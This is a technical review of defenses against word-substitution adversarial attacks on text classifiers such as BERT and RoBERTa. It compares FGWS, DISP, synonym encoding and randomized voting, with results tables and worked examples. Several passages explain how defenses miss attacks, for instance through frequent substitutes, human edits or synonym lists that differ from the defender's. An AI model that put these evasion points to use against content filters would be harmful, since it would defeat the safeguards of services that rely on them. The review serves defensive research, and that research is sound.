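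FGWS misses an attack when the substitute is common enough. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack turned a negative label positive just by changing "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings". "Ancient" has a log frequency of 5.06, or about 160 occurrences, against 8.03 for "old". FGWS left the review unchanged, so the score was zero. Counting pairs of words might have helped, since "same old" is a stock phrase and "same ancient" is not. Lu and colleagues found that the average frequency of word pairs fell in 93.5% of attacked texts, slightly more often than the average frequency of single words did. In their example, "stunning" replaces "impressed" and is more common (22 occurrences against 6), but the two word pairs it forms with its neighbors never occur in the training texts.

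FGWS can also change the wrong word. PWWS replaced "magic", "hard" and "resist" in "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist". FGWS left all three substitutes in place and replaced the original word "unmistakable" with "subtle". Confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4% to 97.8%, for a score of −0.134.

False alarms come from ordinary texts that contain rare words, often names. In one negative review, FGWS replaced "tony hawk" with "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" with "new sea music". The label changed to positive, and the score was 0.836 − 0.343 = 0.493. In a sentence recommending a DVD, FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". Words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors in ordinary GloVe embeddings. With enough such replacements, an ordinary text can score almost as high as the attacked text about the romantic comedy.

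### Comparison with DISP and with simpler rules

Mozes and colleagues ran FGWS and DISP on the same attacks against RoBERTa. The two methods had similar false positive rates, at 9.3% and 9.4% on IMDb, and 11.4% and 11.9% on SST-2.

| Dataset | Attack | F1: DISP / FGWS | Attacks caught: DISP / FGWS | Accuracy after attack | Restored accuracy: DISP / FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Random | 73.6 / 86.6 | 63.6% / 83.5% | 87.3% | 89.2% / 91.0% |
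| IMDb | Prioritized | 89.0 / 91.4 | 87.8% / 92.0% | 41.5% | 81.0% / 85.9% |
| IMDb | Genetic | 78.3 / 85.4 | 70.4% / 81.5% | 47.7% | 74.1% / 80.6% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 75.4 / 82.3 | 66.2% / 76.4% | 41.0% | 68.7% / 75.4% |
| SST-2 | Random | 74.4 / 71.0 | 66.2% / 61.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% / 90.0% |
| SST-2 | Prioritized | 76.3 / 80.3 | 69.1% / 74.7% | 68.9% | 80.8% / 84.8% |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 67.7 / 67.7 | 57.2% / 57.0% | 40.8% | 60.1% / 61.7% |
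| SST-2 | PWWS | 69.6 / 74.2 | 59.6% / 65.6% | 57.4% | 71.0% / 78.2% |

FGWS clearly outperforms DISP on IMDb. The results are closer on SST-2, where the two tie on the genetic attack and DISP does better on the random attack. SST-2 sentences are short, so there are few words to work with, and the frequency gap is also smaller once unknown words are excluded. FGWS still restores more accuracy than DISP in every row, which is a good result given that FGWS uses a lookup table and DISP uses two BERT-sized models.

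The comparison somewhat favors FGWS. Its highest score, 91.4 on IMDb, is for the prioritized attack, which Mozes and colleagues used for tuning. DISP was also trained partly on misspellings, which FGWS was not designed to detect. Of the four attacks, the genetic attack is probably the fairest test because it takes its synonyms from word vectors and was not used for tuning. On that attack, FGWS leads by 7.1 points on IMDb but has no lead on SST-2.

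A simpler rule would replace only words that never occur in the training texts, swapping each for a random related word that does. Mozes and colleagues tested this "naive" baseline on an LSTM and a CNN (another older type of network). Against PWWS on IMDb, it reached an F1 of 45.4 on the CNN, compared with 83.9 for FGWS, and restored accuracy from 10.2% to 27.4%, compared with 70.2% for FGWS. Most substitutes on IMDb are rare but do occur in the training texts, so the naive rule doesn't replace them. On SST-2, where more substitutes are absent from the training texts, the F1 scores are closer, at 55.1 for the naive rule and 63.9 for FGWS, and on the random attack the naive rule has the higher F1.

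Later tests by other groups broadly confirm these figures, at least for BERT-like classifiers. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), whose own attack causes detectors to raise false alarms, reports that FGWS is 80 to 90% accurate on ordinary attacks. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report F1 scores for FGWS of 88.1 on PWWS and 86.7 on TextFooler, with BERT on IMDb.

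The results vary a lot with the classifier, however. When Zhang and colleagues replaced BERT with ALBERT, a smaller relative, FGWS's score against PWWS on IMDb fell to 64.9. With an LSTM, FGWS scored 82.3 against PWWS but 64.4 against TextFooler. Their own detector, built on a masked language model, beat FGWS in 15 of 16 comparisons, and the exception was a PWWS attack. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), FGWS beat the proposed detector on F1 in only a few cases, all of them PWWS attacks, and did worse on subtler attacks such as BAE. This fits the suspicion that FGWS has an advantage when the attacker also uses WordNet.

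### How many flags are right

The F1 scores above assume that every second text is an attack. To see what a flag would mean in a real service, take the PWWS result on IMDb, with 76.4% of attacks caught and 9.3% false alarms, and suppose that one text in 100 is attacked. Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are right:

P(attack | flag) = (0.01 × 0.764) / (0.01 × 0.764 + 0.99 × 0.093) = 0.077

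Out of 10,000 reviews, FGWS would catch 76 of the 100 attacks and also flag 921 ordinary reviews. Only about 8% of its flags would be right. The same rates give very different answers depending on how common attacks are:

| Share of texts attacked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |

Even if FGWS caught all 100 attacks, the share would rise only to 10%, because false alarms would still outnumber them nine to one. Axelsson made the same point about network intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. He also cites research on operators of power stations and other plants, suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. For no more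 than half of FGWS's warnings to be false when one text in 100 is attacked, its false positive rate would have to fall from 9.3% to below 0.8%.

When γ was raised until the false positive rate was about 1%, FGWS caught as few as 33.6% of attacks on IMDb, depending on the attack. At that detection rate, if one text in 100 were attacked, FGWS would flag about 130 of every 10,000 texts, and about a quarter of those flags would be correct. This might be acceptable if a person can review the flagged texts, but FGWS would miss about two-thirds of the attacks.

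An operator could also ignore the flags and always use the label for X', which turns FGWS into a purification method. On ordinary texts, this lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. The CNN's accuracy changed by 0.0 and −1.8 points, and the LSTM's by +1.0 and −2.9.

Whether purifying every text is worth the accuracy lost on unattacked texts again depends on how common attacks are. Against PWWS, FGWS raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts by 34.4 points on IMDb and 20.8 points on SST-2. If all errors count equally, purifying every text reduces total errors once about 0.6% of texts are attacked on IMDb, or about 8% on SST-2. Purification therefore looks reasonable for long reviews even when attacks are fairly rare, but for single sentences it would do more harm than good in most services.

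### Substitutions written by people

All these attacks are programs that work through lists of synonyms. A spammer could also change the words by hand, and people don't choose words the way these programs do.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in IMDb reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's new confidence after each change, and colors marked the words that mattered most to its prediction. In one review, a worker used familiar words to change the label from negative to positive, replacing "boggles the mind" with "amazes the mind" and "one of the dullest movies" with "one of the simplest movies".

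The workers changed the label in 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Successful attacks that kept the original sentiment took them 10.9 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler. But other readers still recognized the original sentiment in only 58% of the workers' successful texts, compared with 93% for TextFooler.

In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) then measured word frequencies in the texts that had kept their sentiment. The human substitutes were rarer than the words they replaced, but only by 0.6 on the log scale (effect size 0.2). For the four automated attacks on the same reviews, the drop ranged from 1.5 for the genetic attack to 2.5 for TextFooler (effect sizes 0.5 to 0.8). A human substitute was thus typically about half as common as the original word, and a TextFooler substitute about a twelfth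 as common.

The human choices also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.1 around that mean of 0.6. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about four in ten of the substitutes were more common than the words they replaced. FGWS would not replace many of these, and it would probably catch far fewer human attacks than automated ones. The study did not measure detection, so this is an inference from word frequencies in one dataset with a fairly small number of texts.

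The crowdworkers show that a substituted word can fool a classifier without being rare. Automated attacks have more difficulty avoiding rare words. In preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues, these attacks succeeded much less often when limited to substitutes as frequent as the original words, because they had fewer words to choose from.

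## Synonym encoding: giving all words of a cluster the same token

FGWS leaves common words alone, so it misses a substitute like "ancient" for "old". The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) treats common and rare words alike. It sorts the dictionary into clusters of near-synonyms and replaces every word with its cluster's token. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019; revised 2021) introduced the method.

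Unlike DISP and FGWS, SEM works only with a classifier retrained on encoded text. Retraining uses the ordinary training texts and labels, with no attacked examples, and doesn't change the classifier's design. Encoding adds little training time. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) measured 11 minutes per pass over IMDb for BERT, with or without encoding. Once the classifier is trained, the defense needs one table lookup per word and one classifier query per text.

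### Building the table of codes

SEM identifies synonyms by the distance between their counter-fitted GloVe vectors, the kind of vectors that the genetic attack and TextFooler also use. Syn(w, δ, k) is the set of words closer to w than a distance δ, limited to the k nearest. Wang, Jin and colleagues chose δ = 0.5 and k = 10.

1. It sorts the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest. No word has a code yet.
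2. It takes the next word w. If w already has a code, it moves on.
3. Otherwise it looks for words in Syn(w, δ, k) that have a code. If there are any, w takes the code of the nearest one. If there are none, w becomes its own code.
4. It gives w's code to every word in Syn(w, δ, k) that still lacks one, and returns to step 2.

Because the method encodes frequent words first, most codes are common words, and an encoded text looks like the original in a plainer vocabulary. The table depends only on the dictionary, the word counts and the vectors, so different classifiers can share it.

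### Seven words, step by step

Take an invented dictionary of seven words, from most to least frequent: great, perfect, huge, superb, tremendous, enormous, faultless. These pairs lie within 0.5 of each other, and all other pairs are farther apart:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| huge, enormous | 0.20 |
| perfect, faultless | 0.25 |
| great, superb | 0.30 |
| huge, tremendous | 0.35 |
| enormous, tremendous | 0.38 |
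| superb, faultless | 0.40 |
| great, tremendous | 0.42 |

The algorithm has work to do for only three of the words:

| Word | Neighbors that already have a code | Code it takes | Neighbors it passes the code to |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | none | great | superb, tremendous |
| perfect | none | perfect | faultless |
| huge | tremendous (code "great") | great | enormous |

The other four words already have codes when the algorithm reaches them. The result is a cluster of five words with the code "great" and a cluster of two with the code "perfect".

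In TextFooler's version of the restaurant review, "great" became "tremendous" and "perfect" became "faultless". Encoding undoes both changes. (The attack also altered "had" and "service", which are not among these seven words.)

The table has two flaws, though. First, "superb" and "faultless" have different codes even though they are closer together than "great" and "tremendous", which share one. Each received its code from a more frequent neighbor before the algorithm could compare the two. Second, "huge" has the code "great", although those two words are more than 0.5 apart. "Tremendous" links their groups because it can mean very good or very large. After encoding, "The bill was enormous" becomes "The bill was great", so the classifier receives the same input for this complaint as it would for a compliment.

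A word with two senses can also cause a split. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms. SEM assigns it to one group, so it loses its connection with the other.

### What the encoding guarantees

Write E(w) for the code of a word w, and E(X) for the text X with every word replaced by its code. The defended system outputs the label that f gives to E(X). Suppose an attacker turns X into X' and every substitute has the same code as the word it replaces. Then

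E(X') = E(X), and therefore f(E(X')) = f(E(X)).

Replacing a word with another from its cluster cannot change the label, because the classifier receives exactly the same input. This holds for any classifier, any number of such substitutions and any search method, even if the attacker knows the whole encoding table. The guarantee also needs no sampling, unlike the certificates that SAFER and RanMASK obtain by voting over randomly altered copies of the text.

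The guarantee is only that substitutions within a cluster won't change the label, so a text that the classifier gets wrong after encoding stays wrong. It doesn't cover inserted words, which some versions of BAE use, or words outside the dictionary. Most importantly, it doesn't cover substitutions across clusters. If a review contains "superb" and the attacker writes "faultless", the classifier's input changes from "great" to "perfect". In the example, those two codes are farther apart than the original words, so encoding can enlarge a small change.

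Wang and Wang (2020) similarly object, in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, that a fixed encoding may move an attacked text to the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. If the classifier labels the unattacked text correctly, this can happen only when the attack replaces at least one word with a word from a different cluster. Their alternative replaces words with random synonyms during both training and use. With this defense, an LSTM kept 82.2% accuracy on IMDb under PWWS, compared with 26.3% for their undefended LSTM. The undefended LSTM in Wang, Jin and colleagues' test scored 2.2%, so the two attacks probably differed in strength and the defended scores are hard to compare.

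### Cluster size and the order of the words

Larger clusters neutralize more of the attacker's substitutions, but they erase more differences that the classifier could have used. Lowering δ to 0.4 in the seven-word example shows both effects. "Tremendous" no longer gets its code from "great", and "huge", "enormous" and "tremendous" form a separate cluster. The enormous bill is now encoded as "huge" instead of "great", which is an improvement. But the attacker's swap of "tremendous" for "great" now changes the classifier's input.

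Wang, Jin and colleagues varied δ from 0 to 1.2 on IMDb. Accuracy under attack rose quickly, peaked at δ = 0.5 and then fell as the clusters took in words that were not synonyms. With δ fixed at 0.5, they varied k from 5 to 15. Accuracy under attack peaked at k = 10 and then declined slowly for the older networks, but k made little difference for BERT. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell only slightly as δ or k grew.

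Some of the merged words may be poor synonyms even after counter-fitting. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists thirty counter-fitted neighbors of "on", among them "in", "to", "for", "circa", "days" and the Spanish "sobre". When encoding "on", SEM would consider at most ten of these, and only those within a distance of 0.5, but others could still get the same token as "on" through their own neighbors.

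To test whether losing distinctions between words matters, Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced a random tenth of the words in AG's News texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary. The accuracy of an ordinary CNN fell by only 2.4%. This is weak support for encoding in general, since a news item usually contains many words that reveal its topic, while the sentiment of a sentence can depend on a single word. The accuracy of encoded classifiers on ordinary texts is better evidence, and encoding lowers it by about 0.5 to 3 points.

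The clusters also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the words. If it visited "superb" first in the example, "great" and "faultless" would get the same code as "superb", and "perfect" would then get that code through "faultless". "Huge", "enormous" and "tremendous" would form a separate cluster. This arguably groups the words better by meaning, but it puts "great" and "tremendous" in different clusters.

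On IMDb, a fully random order gave poor accuracy under attack, though still better than adversarial training. Wang, Jin and colleagues then fixed the positions of the most frequent words and shuffled the rest. BERT did well with the top 400 words in order, while the CNN and the LSTMs needed about 5,000. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. Fixing the positions of common words probably helps because attacks mostly start from them, which makes it most important that they share a code with their own synonyms.

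### Results when the attack runs on the encoded classifier

Wang, Jin and colleagues ran PWWS, the genetic attack and a simpler greedy search directly against the encoded classifiers, which is already a mild adaptive test. They also compared SEM with interval bound propagation, a training method that also provides a certificate. For each word, this method puts a box around the vectors of all permitted substitutes, then computes layer by layer how far the classifier's output could move if the input were anywhere in those boxes. Training minimizes the worst case. The bounds are loose because a box also contains many points that correspond to no word, and for BERT they are too loose to be useful.

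The table gives accuracy under PWWS, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

| Dataset | Classifier | Undefended | Interval bounds | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 4.4% (88.7%) | 72.5% (78.6%) | 71.1% (86.8%) |
| IMDb | LSTM | 2.2% (87.3%) | 70.0% (79.5%) | 77.3% (86.8%) |
| IMDb | BERT | 40.7% (92.3%) | – | 89.3% (89.5%) |
| AG's News | CNN | 37.5% (92.3%) | 86.0% (89.4%) | 80.5% (89.7%) |
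| AG's News | LSTM | 30.0% (92.6%) | 79.5% (86.3%) | 86.5% (90.9%) |
| AG's News | BERT | 68.0% (94.6%) | – | 88.5% (94.1%) |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 10.3% (68.4%) | 61.0% (64.2%) | 52.6% (65.8%) |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 21.1% (71.6%) | 30.0% (51.2%) | 54.9% (69.0%) |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 34.3% (77.7%) | – | 66.8% (76.2%) |

The gains over the undefended classifiers are very large, and SEM reduces accuracy on ordinary texts less than interval bounds do. Under attack, SEM does better than interval bounds on the LSTMs but worse on the CNNs. Adversarial training, with attacked versions of 10% of the training texts, barely helped the LSTM on IMDb (3.6%) and brought BERT to 52.2%.

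Each accuracy under attack was measured on only 200 texts. On IMDb, the classifier had labeled all 200 correctly before the attack. The LSTM's 77.3% appears to be the fraction it still labeled correctly under attack (178 of 200) multiplied by the 86.8% accuracy on ordinary texts. The sampling error is then about 4 points either way, and it reaches 7 points for some other results. The CNN's 71.1% and 72.5% on IMDb are therefore too close to distinguish, but the difference between 2.2% and 77.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

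In the same experiments, a static test would also have overstated SEM's robustness on AG's News. The encoded LSTM correctly classified 90.5% of the texts that PWWS had built against the undefended LSTM. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same accuracy for the encoded LSTM on the sample before any attack, so the static attack did not lower its accuracy. When PWWS attacked the encoded LSTM directly, accuracy fell to 86.5%. The encoded CNN's accuracy was 87.0% in the static test and 80.5% under direct attack.

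Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested the encoding against an attacker who can see inside the classifier. The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to a word's vector would raise the classifier's error fastest, and picks the synonym that lies farthest in that direction. On AG's News, the encoded classifiers kept 78.5 to 85.5% accuracy under this attack, within about 3 points of their scores under PWWS.

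### The attackers used the defender's word vectors

In all of these tests, attacker and defender took their synonyms from the same counter-fitted vectors with the same distance limit, even for PWWS, which normally uses WordNet. Most of the attacker's candidates were therefore words that SEM had been set up to merge. According to Yang and colleagues, the attackers in the original test were also limited to a word's four nearest neighbors, while the encoder considered up to ten.

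Yang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SEM, repeated the test with a limit of eight neighbors and 1,000 texts per dataset. The table shows accuracy on IMDb under PWWS. The last column shows results for their new method, which moves the classifier's word vectors for synonyms close together without making them identical, so "substantial" can stay near both of its groups.

| Classifier | SEM, original test | Interval bounds, original test | SEM, repeated test | Interval bounds, repeated test | New method, repeated test |
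|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 71.1% | 72.5% | 62.2% | 75.9% | 81.1% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 76.1% | 74.0% | 61.9% | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| BERT | 89.3% | – | 72.3% | – | 81.2% |

In the repeated test, SEM's accuracy falls by 9 to 17 points, and on IMDb it is now lower than that of interval bounds on both of the older networks. The original attack on BERT was weak, since it left undefended BERT with 40.7% accuracy, compared with 16.6% in the repeated test. The attacker's short list therefore contributed a good deal to encoded BERT's high original score of 89.3%. Encoded BERT still keeps 72.3% accuracy in the repeated test, far more than undefended BERT, even though the attacker had access to the defended system throughout.

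The repeated test still used the same vectors. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports SEM figures that match Yang and colleagues' to the last decimal, so they were probably reprinted rather than measured independently. The benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues gives attacker and defender different synonym lists, but it doesn't include SEM. There seems to be no published score for SEM against an attacker who uses WordNet or BERT to find synonyms.

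The benchmark tested three other defenses that rely on synonym lists. Li and colleagues ran TextFooler on AG's News, once with the defender using the attacker's list and once with the defender using its own. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%.

| Defense | Same list as the attacker | Different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER (random voting) | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE (adversarial training) | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC (adversarial training) | 39.0% | 28.2% |

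Each defense lost more than half of its gain over undefended BERT when the attacker used a different synonym list from the defender's. The two lists were fairly similar, as one came from counter-fitted GloVe vectors and the other from ordinary GloVe vectors. For words on both lists, the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

SEM would probably lose at least as much against a different list, because it has no other defense once a substitution replaces a word with one from another cluster. PWWS with WordNet turned "smart" into "impertinent" and "sweet" into "odoriferous", and vectors trained on ordinary usage probably wouldn't put either pair within 0.5. BERT's suggestions may fit the sentence without being synonyms. *SemRoDe* (2024) proposes testing defenses trained on one synonym set against attackers who use others, and SEM still needs to be tested this way.

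### Robust Encodings and exact worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on it, because an attack finds only some of the texts that would fool the classifier. Interval bounds give a lower limit, which may be far below the true value. With an encoder, the exact value can often be computed.

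In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) applied this method to misspellings. They let the attacker make one edit to every word, leaving its first and last letters in place. The four words "the movie was miserable" then have 431,842,320 possible versions, and an average SST-2 sentence has about 10^97, too many to run a classifier on. But many versions share an encoding, so it is enough to list the codes that each word can reach, form all combinations and run the classifier once on each. If the classifier is right every time, no permitted misspelling can fool it. With the better of their two encoders, 66% of SST-2 sentences had just one possible encoding. Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful on the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 possible encodings.

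They also made the trade-off in SEM's clusters explicit. An encoding is stable if few codes are reachable from each word, and faithful if it keeps different words apart. For a division C of the dictionary into clusters, with ρ(w) as the frequency of word w and B(w) as the set of codes its misspellings can reach, stability is

Stab(C) = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fidelity, Fid(C), is lower the more the encoding blurs frequent words together. Merging two words with frequencies p and q costs 2pq/(p + q). For two words that each make up 1% of all text, the cost is 0.01. If one of them makes up only 0.01%, the cost is about fifty times smaller. Their clustering starts with every word on its own and keeps merging the pair of clusters that most improves

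γ · Fid(C) + (1 − γ) · Stab(C)

until no merge helps. They chose γ = 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case accuracy on SST-2's development set. At γ = 0, any two words that share a possible misspelling end up in the same cluster, along with everything linked to them through a chain of such pairs.

The table gives averages over six language tasks, all with BERT as the classifier. For the first two systems, the figures under attack can't be calculated exactly, so they come from a limited search and are upper limits.

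| System | Ordinary texts | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Trained typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Encoding, linked words merged (γ = 0) | 72.7% | 70.0% exactly |
| Encoding, γ = 0.3 | 76.1% | 71.3% exactly |

The corrector has to predict the intended word, much as DISP does, and a wrong prediction can cause a classification error, whereas the encoder only has to give all versions of a word the same token. The encoder lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by 10 points, far more than SEM does, because short words share many misspellings. The same encoder was used for all six tasks, although the classifier had to be trained on encoded text for each.

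Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to synonyms but did not test this. For SEM, the calculation would be simple on short texts. In the seven-word example, an attacker limited to neighbors within 0.5 can replace "superb" with "great" or "faultless", so each "superb" can end up with either of two codes. A sentence containing "superb" twice has nine versions but only four encodings. A long film review with twenty such words would have 2^20 encodings, or about a million, and the exact method would require a lot of computation.

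Merging all linked words would remove the crossings, but in the example it would put all seven words in one cluster. In a real dictionary, chains of near-synonyms could join words with quite different meanings.

A worst-case score is exact only for a stated set of changes. For misspellings, "one edit inside the word" is a rule that anyone can check, although an attacker may break it. No comparable rule defines a word's synonyms, so an exact score for SEM would hold only for one synonym list, and an attacker using another list could do more damage.

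## Randomized Substitution and Vote: classifying many altered copies

Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V) makes many copies of the input text, replaces words in them with random synonyms, and takes a vote over the labels a classifier gives the copies. It works with an ordinary classifier, unlike SEM, which gives each word one fixed code and needs a classifier trained on encoded text. If the vote disagrees with the classifier's label for the input text, RS&V flags the text as attacked and returns the voted label.

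### Breaking up the attacker's combination

Wang and colleagues treat an attack as a search for a combination of substitutes that influence one another and together mislead the classifier. TextFooler, for example, made a fourth substitution in the restaurant review because the first three weren't enough. Random changes should therefore break the combination, even when the defender doesn't know which words the attacker changed.

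In one test, TextFooler attacked 1,000 AG's News texts that a CNN had classified correctly. Random words in both the original and attacked texts were then replaced with a token meaning "unknown". With 40% of the words masked, the CNN still correctly labeled over 90% of the original texts and about half of the attacked ones. Using random synonyms instead of masks recovered more attacked texts and caused fewer errors on the originals, since a synonym keeps most of a word's meaning.

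### The algorithm

RS&V works as follows for a text X of n words, where z(X)_y is the raw score the classifier gives label y before converting the scores into confidences.

1. It protects the most frequent words, such as "a" and "the", from replacement. These are the top share s of words by frequency in the training texts.
2. It copies X, picks n · p of the unprotected words at random, and replaces each with a random member of its synonym set. It does this k times, which gives the copies X_1, …, X_k.
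3. It runs the classifier on every copy and adds up the scores for each label: V_y = z(X_1)_y + … + z(X_k)_y.
4. It compares the label with the highest total V_y to the classifier's label for X. If they differ, it flags X and returns the voted label. Otherwise it returns the original label.

The synonym sets combine WordNet with up to six neighbors among counter-fitted word vectors. Wang and colleagues made 25 copies of each text and set p to 60% on AG's News and Yahoo! Answers and to 80% on IMDb, so RS&V can rewrite most of a text. It requires no training but, unlike the voting schemes SAFER and RanMASK, provides no certificate.

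In an example with invented scores, the classifier gives the attacked review "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services" 0.1 for positive and 0.5 for negative, which works out to a 60% probability that the review is negative. RS&V makes three copies of the review and changes three of the nine words in each, because p is set to one third.

| Copy | Positive | Negative | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
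| Our waiter was great and we assumed flawless services | 2.6 | −1.9 | positive |
| Our server was huge and we supposed faultless service | −0.3 | 0.4 | negative |
| Our host was tremendous and we took perfect services | 1.4 | −0.8 | positive |
| Total | 3.7 | −2.3 | positive |

The voted label is positive and the original prediction was negative, so RS&V flags the review and returns "positive".

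Adding scores differs from counting labels because a copy with a large gap between its two scores affects the result more than a copy with a small gap. If the third copy had scored −0.2 for positive and 0.3 for negative, two of the three copies would have been labeled negative, but the totals would still favor positive, 2.1 to −1.2.

Real copies are often clumsier than these. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, TextFooler had caused a classifier to label a news item about a browser flaw as world news instead of science and technology, with 54.2% confidence. One copy read "a security flaw that blue users at risk", where "blue" had replaced "puts". The vote still returned the right topic with 93.6% confidence. DISP and FGWS also recovered the topic, but with only 56.6% and 61.5% confidence, and none of the three methods restored the original wording.

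### Results on static attacks

Wang and colleagues compared RS&V with DISP and FGWS on 1,000 texts from each dataset, using five attacks built against the undefended classifiers. The attacks were the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, the attack that uses only predicted labels, and PSO, which takes substitutes from the lexical database HowNet and finds a combination with particle swarm optimization. These are the results for BERT on IMDb. The accuracy figures cover all the sampled texts, including those on which the attack failed.

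| Attack | F1: DISP / FGWS / RS&V | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy: DISP / FGWS / RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 77.5 / 90.9 / 96.0 | 15.4% | 64.3% / 80.6% / 87.8% |
| PWWS | 72.2 / 88.2 / 95.4 | 26.7% | 63.7% / 79.5% / 88.2% |
| PSO | 84.1 / 92.9 / 96.9 | 5.6% | 68.7% / 82.0% / 88.5% |
| TextFooler | 77.6 / 93.2 / 97.2 | 9.5% | 62.0% / 83.0% / 89.1% |
| Label-only | 86.7 / 94.0 / 97.2 | 15.7% | 74.5% / 84.8% / 89.9% |

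The average F1 is 96.5 for RS&V, 91.8 for FGWS and 79.6 for DISP. The classifier's accuracy on unattacked reviews was 91.9%, so RS&V restores nearly all the accuracy lost to the attacks.

RS&V also has the highest average F1 for every other combination of dataset and classifier, but its lead over FGWS varies a lot.

| Dataset | Classifier | DISP | FGWS | RS&V | Lead over FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
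| AG's News | CNN | 84.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 8.8 |
| AG's News | BERT | 78.9 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 5.0 |
| AG's News | RoBERTa | 75.7 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 8.5 |
| IMDb | CNN | 69.2 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 8.1 |
| IMDb | BERT | 79.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 77.7 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 4.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 68.9 | 78.6 | 92.8 | 14.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 76.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 4.2 |
| Yahoo! Answers | RoBERTa | 68.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 2.1 |

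On Yahoo! Answers with RoBERTa, RS&V leads FGWS by only 0.8 points against PWWS and 0.5 against TextFooler. TextFooler succeeded on about 330 texts there, so half a point is a difference of a few texts. The two methods are similarly close under the label-only attack on BERT and AG's News, where RS&V scores 90.8 and FGWS 90.5.

RS&V takes its synonyms from the same sources as PWWS, the genetic attack and TextFooler. This kind of overlap probably also helped FGWS and SEM, but it may matter less for RS&V. Its F1 against PSO, which uses a different source, is between 92.2 and 97.4, usually at least as high as its F1 against the other attacks. However, none of the five attacks takes its substitutes from BERT, unlike BAE and BERT-Attack.

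Turning on RS&V changed accuracy on ordinary texts by between −0.9 and +1.3 points. Wang and colleagues report no false positive rates, and the accuracy change doesn't reveal them, because a vote can correct the classifier's mistakes as well as introduce new ones. If half the texts in the test were attacks, an F1 of 97.2 could mean that RS&V caught every attack with a false positive rate of 5.8%, or that it caught 94.6% of attacks with no false positives. In a service where one text in 100 is an attack, anywhere from 15% to 100% of the flagged texts could then be attacks. FGWS has a threshold that an operator can raise to reduce false positives, but the published version of RS&V has no such threshold.

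### Settings and cost

Wang and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on AG's News, with the CNN and TextFooler, and averaged five runs for each.

- As the share of replaced words p rose from zero, accuracy on attacked texts increased steeply until about 60%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell slightly.
- With k = 1, accuracy was at its lowest on both kinds of text. It rose with more copies and was stable from about 10.
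- Accuracy on attacked texts was highest when RS&V protected the top 2% of words. It fell sharply when more words were protected, while accuracy on ordinary texts hardly moved.

An attacker's substitutes are usually rare words, so the method can probably still replace most of them when more of the common words are protected. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that changing the words around the substitutes also helps.

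With 25 copies, RS&V needs 26 classifier runs per text, compared with two for FGWS. The copies don't depend on one another, so a server can process them together, but every text still requires the extra computation, whether or not it was attacked. Since accuracy was already stable at 10 copies, 11 runs might be enough, at least for short news items.

Other voting detectors can need more predictions. VoteTRANS (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) replaces one word at a time with each of its synonyms and takes a separate vote for each word. It flags the text as soon as one of these votes disagrees with the original label. With a second classifier also voting, it needed an average of 216 predictions per text on AG's News and 1,151 on IMDb. Testing only the most important words reduced these averages to 32 and 61, with some loss of F1.

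### Interaction between substitutes, or closeness to the boundary

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* that attacked texts lie only just past the classifier's decision boundary. This is a simpler explanation for their recovery than interaction between their substitutes, so recovery alone doesn't show that the substitutes interact.

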